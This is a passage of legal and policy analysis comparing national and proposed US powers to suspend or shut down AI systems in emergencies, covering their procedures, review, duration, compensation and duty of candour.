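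In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, almost three years after the suspension had ended. OpenAI had complied with the suspension instead of fighting it, so the annulment does not show whether a court would have upheld it.

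### Ireland's application over Grok

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to restrict how X, the social media company, used Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Irish law allows such an application when people's rights need urgent protection, and the commission had never made one before as Europe's lead authority for a company.

Within days, X gave the court an undertaking to stop using posts it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August. The undertaking concerned X's own conduct and was not an undertaking in damages. Breaking it could have put the company in contempt of court. In September, X agreed to make the undertaking permanent, and the commission dropped the case.

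Grok stayed available to users throughout. The court never had to decide whether X had broken the law, which allowed a quick settlement but left other developers without guidance. The commission opened a full inquiry into Grok's training the following April.

Stopping further data collection does not remove what a model has already learned, so the remedy came late for people whose posts X had already used. Ireland's approach worked because the commission wanted to stop a continuing practice and X was willing to negotiate. It would not have worked against an AI agent that could do its damage before the first hearing.

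### Britain's rejected shutdown power

In May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much broader power for Britain. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Ten other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, and one independent, signed it. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, also backed it.

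The amendment had several good safeguards. It would have required the minister to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days and to try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, set up a secure channel for receiving orders, and hold regular drills. Before restarting, an operator would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another.

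Under the amendment, the High Court could have confirmed, varied or cancelled requirements, added new ones, or ordered compensation. The power to order compensation was a departure, because English courts do not normally require public bodies to promise to pay for losses caused by a wrongful injunction. But the amendment gave no criteria for awarding compensation.

It also had a serious gap. The right to go to the High Court covered the minister's enforcement powers, such as closing the premises of a company that had failed to install the equipment, but not the shutdown order itself. A company could have challenged that order only by ordinary judicial review, in which a judge mainly asks whether the minister acted lawfully and reasonably. The shutdown order also had no time limit.

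MPs debated the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments they voted on, which did not include Sobel's. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then proposed a similar clause in the House of Lords. Their text, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and added prison sentences of up to two years for breaching those duties.

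The new text accidentally made the gap worse. Its drafters inserted a paragraph on prison sentences without updating the cross-references that followed, so the clause on notifying companies of their right to go to court referred to that paragraph instead of the one on enforcement powers. A judge would probably have corrected such an obvious mistake, but a company in an emergency should not have to rely on that.

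Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government disagreed, and the Cabinet Office said on 11 September that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or build it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

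That objection is good against a ban on a model that runs on American servers, but poor if an agent in a British data centre is attacking British hospitals, because shutting down the data centre might stop the attack. The government could reasonably reply that such cases will be rare and that a shutdown would cut off the data centre's other customers. The bill would also let ministers give directions to regulated companies for national security, and this power might cover some of the same emergencies.

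On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Better access to evidence would help officials decide when a halt is justified, but they would still need a power to order one.

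### Judges and the Online Safety Act

Britain already has a more careful way to cut off an online service. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services on which people share or search for content, the communications regulator, Ofcom, must ask a court to restrict a service. The court can make two kinds of order. A service restriction order requires other companies to stop supporting the service, for example by no longer processing its payments. An access restriction order requires companies such as internet providers and app stores to restrict British users' access to it.

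A judge can make an interim version of either order before anyone has proved a breach. The judge must find that the service is probably breaking its duties and that the risk of harm is too serious to wait for proof. For an access restriction, the judge must also find that a service restriction would not be enough. The judge must consider the rights of the service, its British users and the companies that would carry out the order. If Ofcom applies without notice, it must explain why, and it owes the full duty of candour.

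An interim order ends on the date it specifies, or earlier if the court decides on the full order. The judge therefore has to consider duration at the start. But the Act sets no maximum, so the judge could choose a distant date.

Where a few days' delay is tolerable, these orders are a better model for AI than Sobel's amendment. The Act requires milder measures first and brings in a judge before the service goes offline. But it was written for social media and search engines, and would not cover a company's private coding agent. It also requires a probable breach, so it could not be used against a dangerous system that broke no rule. And blocking visitors from a website would not stop an agent already operating on other people's computers.

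### South Korea's shutdown request

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse, which the law does not define. A hospital supplier might reasonably refuse because a sudden stop would endanger patients, but a company might also cite lost profits and dispute the request while people were at risk.

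Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to the whole central government and no institution exists to prepare for using it. Several agencies could also make conflicting requests, or each could wait for another to act.

A newer Korean law, the Framework Act on AI, took effect in January 2026. It lets the science minister order a company to stop breaking its safety duties, but only after an investigation. This requirement gives the company more protection than a shutdown request does, but makes the order much less useful in an emergency.

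Neither law has its own review procedure, so a company has to rely on Korea's general administrative law. Agencies must normally give a company notice and a chance to comment before imposing a duty on it, except when public safety requires urgent action. The company can then sue to cancel the decision, which stays in force unless a court suspends it to prevent harm that would be hard to repair. The government might argue that a request is not a decision a court can review, but that argument is weak because the company has a duty to comply. To get compensation, the company must show that an official broke the law deliberately or negligently.

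### China's suspension orders

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct unlawful content or if "the circumstances are serious". Regulators therefore do not always have to give the provider a chance to correct the problem first.

Rules on human-like AI companions took effect in July 2026. According to Perez, a provider that discovers a major security threat in its service must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the records. Regulators can suspend new registrations while the provider makes corrections, and order it to stop the service if it refuses to make them. Suspending registrations is a useful intermediate step because it avoids exposing new users to the danger while letting existing users keep their companion.

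A provider usually has 60 days after learning of the order to ask for administrative reconsideration, a review within the government. It can also sue. The order normally stays in force during a challenge, but a court can suspend it if enforcing it would cause irreparable loss and suspending it would not harm the public interest. If the order counts as a penalty that closes a business, the provider can demand a hearing beforehand.

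On paper, Chinese law is stricter about after-the-fact justifications than American law. An agency that is sued must prove its decision was lawful, and it may not collect new evidence from the provider or witnesses during the case. In practice, this protection is probably weak, because the main internet regulator is also an office of the Communist Party and judges answer to the Party too.

China's State Compensation Law covers unlawful orders to close a business, but it compensates businesses only for necessary running costs during the closure, such as rent and wages. A developer that lost $560 million in a 14-day halt might recover its office rent and payroll for those two weeks, but not its lost profits.

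### Vietnam's suspension power

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Government agencies can also order a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary". They can act faster than under the EU's Article 79 because they do not have to wait for the company to fail to act. Perez considers the law's allocation of responsibility for stopping AI the most complete of any national law he surveyed.

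The requirement of an incident has one exception, for systems already running when the law took effect. These systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can ask for a system to be suspended or shut down if they find that it risks causing serious harm. The incident-based power would not apply to an equally dangerous new system until it hurt somebody.

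The law calls the suspension temporary but sets no maximum length. A company can complain to the agency, or sue within a year and ask the court to suspend the decision in the meantime. A separate statute provides compensation for some kinds of unlawful official decisions.

### The powers side by side

Of the laws in the table, only the GDPR sets a maximum length for its emergency orders, and only the British amendment provided specifically for compensation. Only the Online Safety Act always requires a judge's approval before a service loses access. None of the laws requires officials who order a halt without going to court to publish their evidence. In the table, "general law" means that a company would have to sue under rules that apply to all official decisions.

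| Power | Decision-maker | Prior hearing | Duration | Review | Compensation | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | No fixed limit | National courts; the Commission if anyone objects | General law | Exact grounds only |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | No fixed limit | EU courts | General law | Exact grounds only |
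| GDPR, Article 66 | National data-protection authority | Depends on national law | Three months | National courts; the Board decides on lasting measures | General law | Reasons sent to other authorities |
| British amendment (rejected by the government) | Secretary of State | None required | No fixed limit | Judicial review; High Court for enforcement measures | High Court could order it, for enforcement measures | Duty begins in court |
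| Online Safety Act, interim orders | Judge | Yes, unless Ofcom justifies applying without notice | Until the date in the order or the full decision | Appeal | Only if the judge requires an undertaking | Full duty if without notice |
| South Korea, shutdown request | Head of any central agency | Yes, unless urgent | No fixed limit | Administrative courts | If an official was at fault | No specific duty |
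| China, suspension order | Regulators | On request, if the order counts as a closure penalty | No fixed limit | Reconsideration or courts | Running costs, if unlawful | No specific duty, but the agency must prove its case |
| Vietnam, suspension order | Government agencies | None specified in the AI law | Temporary, with no fixed limit | Complaint or courts | For certain unlawful decisions | No specific duty |

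## Emergency halts in American bills

No federal statute gives American officials a power designed to halt AI systems, but several proposals would create one. The AI Kill Switch Act and the first version of the FRONTIER Act date from July 2026. By early December there were also a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and California's government has recommended a power for the state. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a similar federal power, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

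Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. But new bills often reuse text from old ones, so mistakes in the current drafts could carry over.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It applies only to companies that offer others systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that took in at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. A start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would be exempt unless the Secretary changed these definitions by regulation.

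The Secretary must first determine that one of the bill's listed incidents has occurred, and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of them can veto the order. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it can range from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down. The sponsors' text, a U.S. House of Representatives print dated 13 July, then sets out these steps:

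- The developer must preserve the model's learned parameters and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The agency checks this by audit or inspection.
- The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the determination behind the order, and the actions ordered. The report has no deadline.
- The developer has 48 hours from the order to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The petition does not stay the order.
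- The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as refusal.
- The developer can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days.
- After notice and a hearing, the Secretary can fine a developer up to $20 million for each day it disobeys. The Attorney General can also sue to enforce the order.

Under the first deadline, a company that received an order on a Friday evening, as Anthropic did in June, would have only until Sunday evening to petition. The official who issued the order would also have decided the petition. Treating silence as refusal stops the Secretary from stalling, but leaves the judges without an explanation of why the developer's arguments failed.

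The D.C. Circuit would have no deadline either. In the supply-chain case, it agreed to hear the case quickly but still took more than five months to rule after refusing to suspend the designation. The bill does not prevent the court from staying a halt during its review, as federal appeals courts can usually do with agency orders. The developer's request for a stay would therefore probably matter more than the final judgment.

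An order under the bill has no expiry date and no conditions for restarting the model. If the developer installed a fix on the tenth day, the Secretary could lift the halt, but the 48 hours for a petition would have passed, and the bill would not require the Secretary to answer a new request. A court could review the order, but it would be slow to determine whether the fix works.

The bill does not provide for compensation or impose an express duty of candour. The report to Congress need not mention test results that contradict the Secretary or explain why a milder measure would not have worked. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to notice what the Secretary left out of the report.

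The fines may be too small to make a large developer obey. In the payment-system example, obeying the halt would cost the developer $40 million a day, or $560 million over 14 days, while the fines for disobeying would total at most $280 million. If the developer disobeyed, the government would need a court order to stop the agent and would lose much of the advantage of acting without a judge.

Two smaller clauses also slow the use of this power. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days. The bill also excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the developer corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this clause lets a developer whose off switch failed in an emergency take a month to repair it without being fined. The sponsors presumably wanted to forgive minor faults in routine compliance,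 and they could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

The sponsors describe the bill as a response to two events of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and the June directive (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill fits neither event very well, because it excludes testing and does not count a user's bypass of safeguards as an incident. Lieu's office also complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, but the department could do so again because the bill does not make its own procedure exclusive.

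### Provisional and final orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a much more detailed procedure. It gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. In the U.S. House text, the Secretary begins with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary must let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. In that case, the Secretary must explain the imminent danger in writing when serving the order and offer the developer a prompt chance to fix the problem afterwards.

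The order can cover a model's development, release or internal use, and it can be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access. It must identify the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the halt, and describe any repair that would be enough. It also applies to modified versions of the model unless it exempts them, so a developer could not escape it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

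The table shows the latest dates for a developer that requests a hearing on the last possible day.

| Day after the order is served | Latest point in the procedure |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Congress receives a copy and the preliminary reasons |
| 10 | The developer requests a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
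| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the halt by requesting a hearing at once. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and the provisional order lapses 7 days after the decision, so it would end by day 37 unless a final order replaced it. If the Secretary never decides, no final order is possible and the halt ends on day 45. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a halt stays in force if the official ignores the developer's petition.

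The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each renewal requires a new written finding based on current facts, so the Secretary could not repeat the original reasons, as the SEC did with Canadian Javelin. But the standard of proof stays the same however long the halt lasts, and no judge has to approve a renewal.

The rules on ending a halt are better. The Secretary must lift the order, wholly or partly, once the developer meets the stated conditions or the danger is gone. A developer can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary can quickly reject a repeat application that contains nothing new.

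At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information the order was based on. This falls short of a duty of candour, because the Secretary could rely on a failed test and keep a later pass secret. The drafters could fix this by requiring the department to disclose everything relevant it knows. They would also need a procedure for classified evidence, because the hearing clause makes no exception for it.

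### When a court can review a FRONTIER order

The bill's worst flaw is that no court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, no court can ever rule on whether the halt was lawful. An official could therefore switch off the payment agent for 45 days, costing its developer $1.8 billion, without ever having to defend the order to a judge.

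The bill makes an exception for claims that the power itself, or the Secretary's position under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that accused the Secretary of punishing it for its opinions would instead be arguing that a valid power had been misused. American judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a court might hear the case anyway. But Congress should not accidentally undo the rule from *Sloan* that courts can review short orders after they end.

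After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The lawsuit does not stay the order. The judge can suspend it only after determining that it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which seems to rule out a temporary stay while the judge studies the evidence. Giving the department's experts this much protection would be reasonable in the first few days of an emergency, but by this stage the model may have been off for more than a month.

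The July text would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order that ignored the procedure. This restriction is weak because officials choose which ground to give. If the Commerce Department described a danger as serious but not catastrophic, it could still use export law, which has far fewer safeguards, so a less dangerous model would get less protection from officials than a more dangerous one.

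The penalties are stronger than those in the Kill Switch Act, even though the maximum fine is only $10 million a day, because anyone who willfully violates an order faces up to 10 years in prison. A company might treat a fine as a business expense, but prison is likely to deter its executives. The bill provides no compensation for a wrongful halt.

### The later federal bills

Representative Jay Obernolte is no longer Representative Lori Trahan's formal partner on the revised FRONTIER Act, although the two are still talking. The clearest change is that the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. In a statement published by Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters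 had praised that version for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork". The revised bill still relies on independent evaluators, contains no binding federal safety standards, and lets the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* does not discuss the revised bill's timetable or its rules on court review, so the July clauses described above may not match the revised ones.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The government would not need an emergency order to stop an unreleased model, because it could withhold the licence. Delay would then hurt the developer instead of the public. A hostile official could punish a company by processing its application slowly, which is harder to challenge than a signed and dated order. Licensing cannot replace the power to halt a released model, because some dangers appear only after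 release, as the alleged bypass of Fable's filters did.

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the bill's halt power as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, and promises due process. Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the draft text on 2 December.

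The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. That would address Mowshowitz's concern that, under Anthropic's draft, the government might depend on an evaluator the lab had picked. This draft would also let CAISI, a federal AI centre, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a limit could restrict a company for years, so it needs its own hearing and review even though it is not an emergency halt.

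Hashim and colleagues point out that the Commerce Secretary would get the halt power almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. They object that this is a long time to wait for protection from the models. The delay would also leave the Secretary with a halt power but without the safety standards and test results that are supposed to guide its use. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting each halt order issued during those 18 months to a week or two unless a judge extends it.

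### Anthropic's draft and its reception

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to win in a federal court in Washington before it could block a model. Anthropic had good reason to want this, because the government had acted against it twice that year. If a cabinet secretary had tried to use such a power to punish the company for its public statements, a judge would have heard its side before any customer lost access.

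The drawback is delay. Judge Lin took 17 days to grant Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the supply-chain case, which was quick for a dispute of that size. In the payment-system example, a real flaw would let thieves steal about $1 billion a week, or about $2.4 billion in 17 days. A court could move faster in an obvious emergency, but the department would still first have to prepare its own detailed case.

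Politico published the draft on 16 October, and many AI safety advocates were furious. Hashim argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, partly because it would bar state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", made the same point. This clause could have blocked much of the lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco the following month to stop frontier development. The July FRONTIER Act also overrode some state laws, but its exclusivity clause bound only federal officials.

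Critics also found the draft too rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or define a safe model, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding many state protections should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everybody.

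Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including rules on companies' security, on models that escape containment, and on AI systems that automate AI research. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state law was "not precise enough", promised to revise it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Stanciuc reported the promised revision four days after the leak, so the backlash had an effect. But even with the clause on state law changed, the department would still have to win in court before it could stop anything.

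### California's recommendations

California's government published recommendations on 18 November that take the opposite approach. They would let the state shut down a model in an emergency before a court reviews the decision, and would add mandatory safety standards set by the state. The recommendations are not a bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to adopt them.

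Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises these recommendations and the federal proposals of the same week for assuming that somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe. It asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who would have the authority to order one, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. A state power also raises a practical question that a federal one does not, because if California orders a developer in San Francisco to switch off its servers, users in Texas and Germany lose the model too. An order limited to users in California would avoid this, but it would do little against an agent that can attack Californian hospitals from anywhere.

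Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down promptly. When shutting down a model, developers would have had to consider, as appropriate, whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids. Newsom objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

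The clause on disruption was a good idea, but the current bills apply it more narrowly. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown technology, but not when issuing an order. When issuing an order, the Secretary would know which hospitals were using the model that week, which a rule written a year earlier could not take into account. The requirement that an order be proportionate might still lead a careful Secretary to consider disruption.

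### The proposals side by side

In the table, a dash marks a point that the accounts of the proposal described above leave open.

| Proposal | Decision-maker | Prior approval | Duration | Stay | Review | Compensation | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | None, but must consult two officials | No limit | Not automatic; the court could grant one | Secretary within 5 days of a petition; D.C. Circuit | None | No express duty |
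| FRONTIER Act (July) | Secretary of Commerce | None, but the developer responds first unless the danger is too urgent | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None for a provisional order; for a final one, only if the court finds it unlawful | Hearing decided within 30 days of a request; district court after a final order | None | Must disclose the information relied on |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department | — | — | — | — | — | — |
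| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Developer needs a licence before release | — | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of Commerce | — | — | — | Sponsors promise due process | — | — |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Judge must approve | — | Not needed before the ruling, because the model keeps running | Judge decides first, without deference | — | Department must make a detailed case |
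| California's recommendations | State | No court approval | — | — | Court, after the shutdown | — | — |

Neither July bill provides compensation for developers after a wrongful halt, so the ordinary limits on suing the US government would apply. Both bills leave the first review of an order to the department that issued it. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to delegate the hearing to an officer, but the Secretary chooses that officer.

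### Complaints from both sides

Some critics think proposals like these leave too much to the companies. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Encode, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and other groups asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set mandatory safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act lets states set stricter rules but contains no binding federal standards. Without such standards, a developer ordered to halt a deployment can argue that nobody told it what level of danger was unacceptable.

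The opposite complaint is that officials get too much discretion. Londoño's argument that few clear limits stop officials from punishing AI companies applies to the Kill Switch Act, whose orders never expire, and to the FRONTIER Act, which bars court review for the first 45 days. The bills' vague wording adds to the problem, because a Secretary who dislikes a company has more room to act against it when the law refers to a "present or impending" risk than when it requires a particular test result.

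The sponsors have answered parts of both complaints. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model, and his office says the response would match the severity of the incident. Moran, his Republican partner, says AI should keep advancing while people remain able to control it. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act's civil penalties and halt power would replace trust in companies' promises. Beyer has invited experts to comment on the text. Peters said that criticism from researchers and civil society improved the FRONTIER Act between its first draft and July.

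Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence of support for the bill than it appears, because a voter can want every developer to have an off switch without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

The Kill Switch Act allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened, but supporters sometimes describe a broader power. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in a clause about the gradual controls that regulators might require companies to build.

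Both complaints therefore hold for the Kill Switch Act. Requiring an incident could delay an urgent halt, yet a hostile Secretary could still use a trivial incident to switch off a company's main product. The company would argue that this was disproportionate, but the model could stay off until a court agreed.
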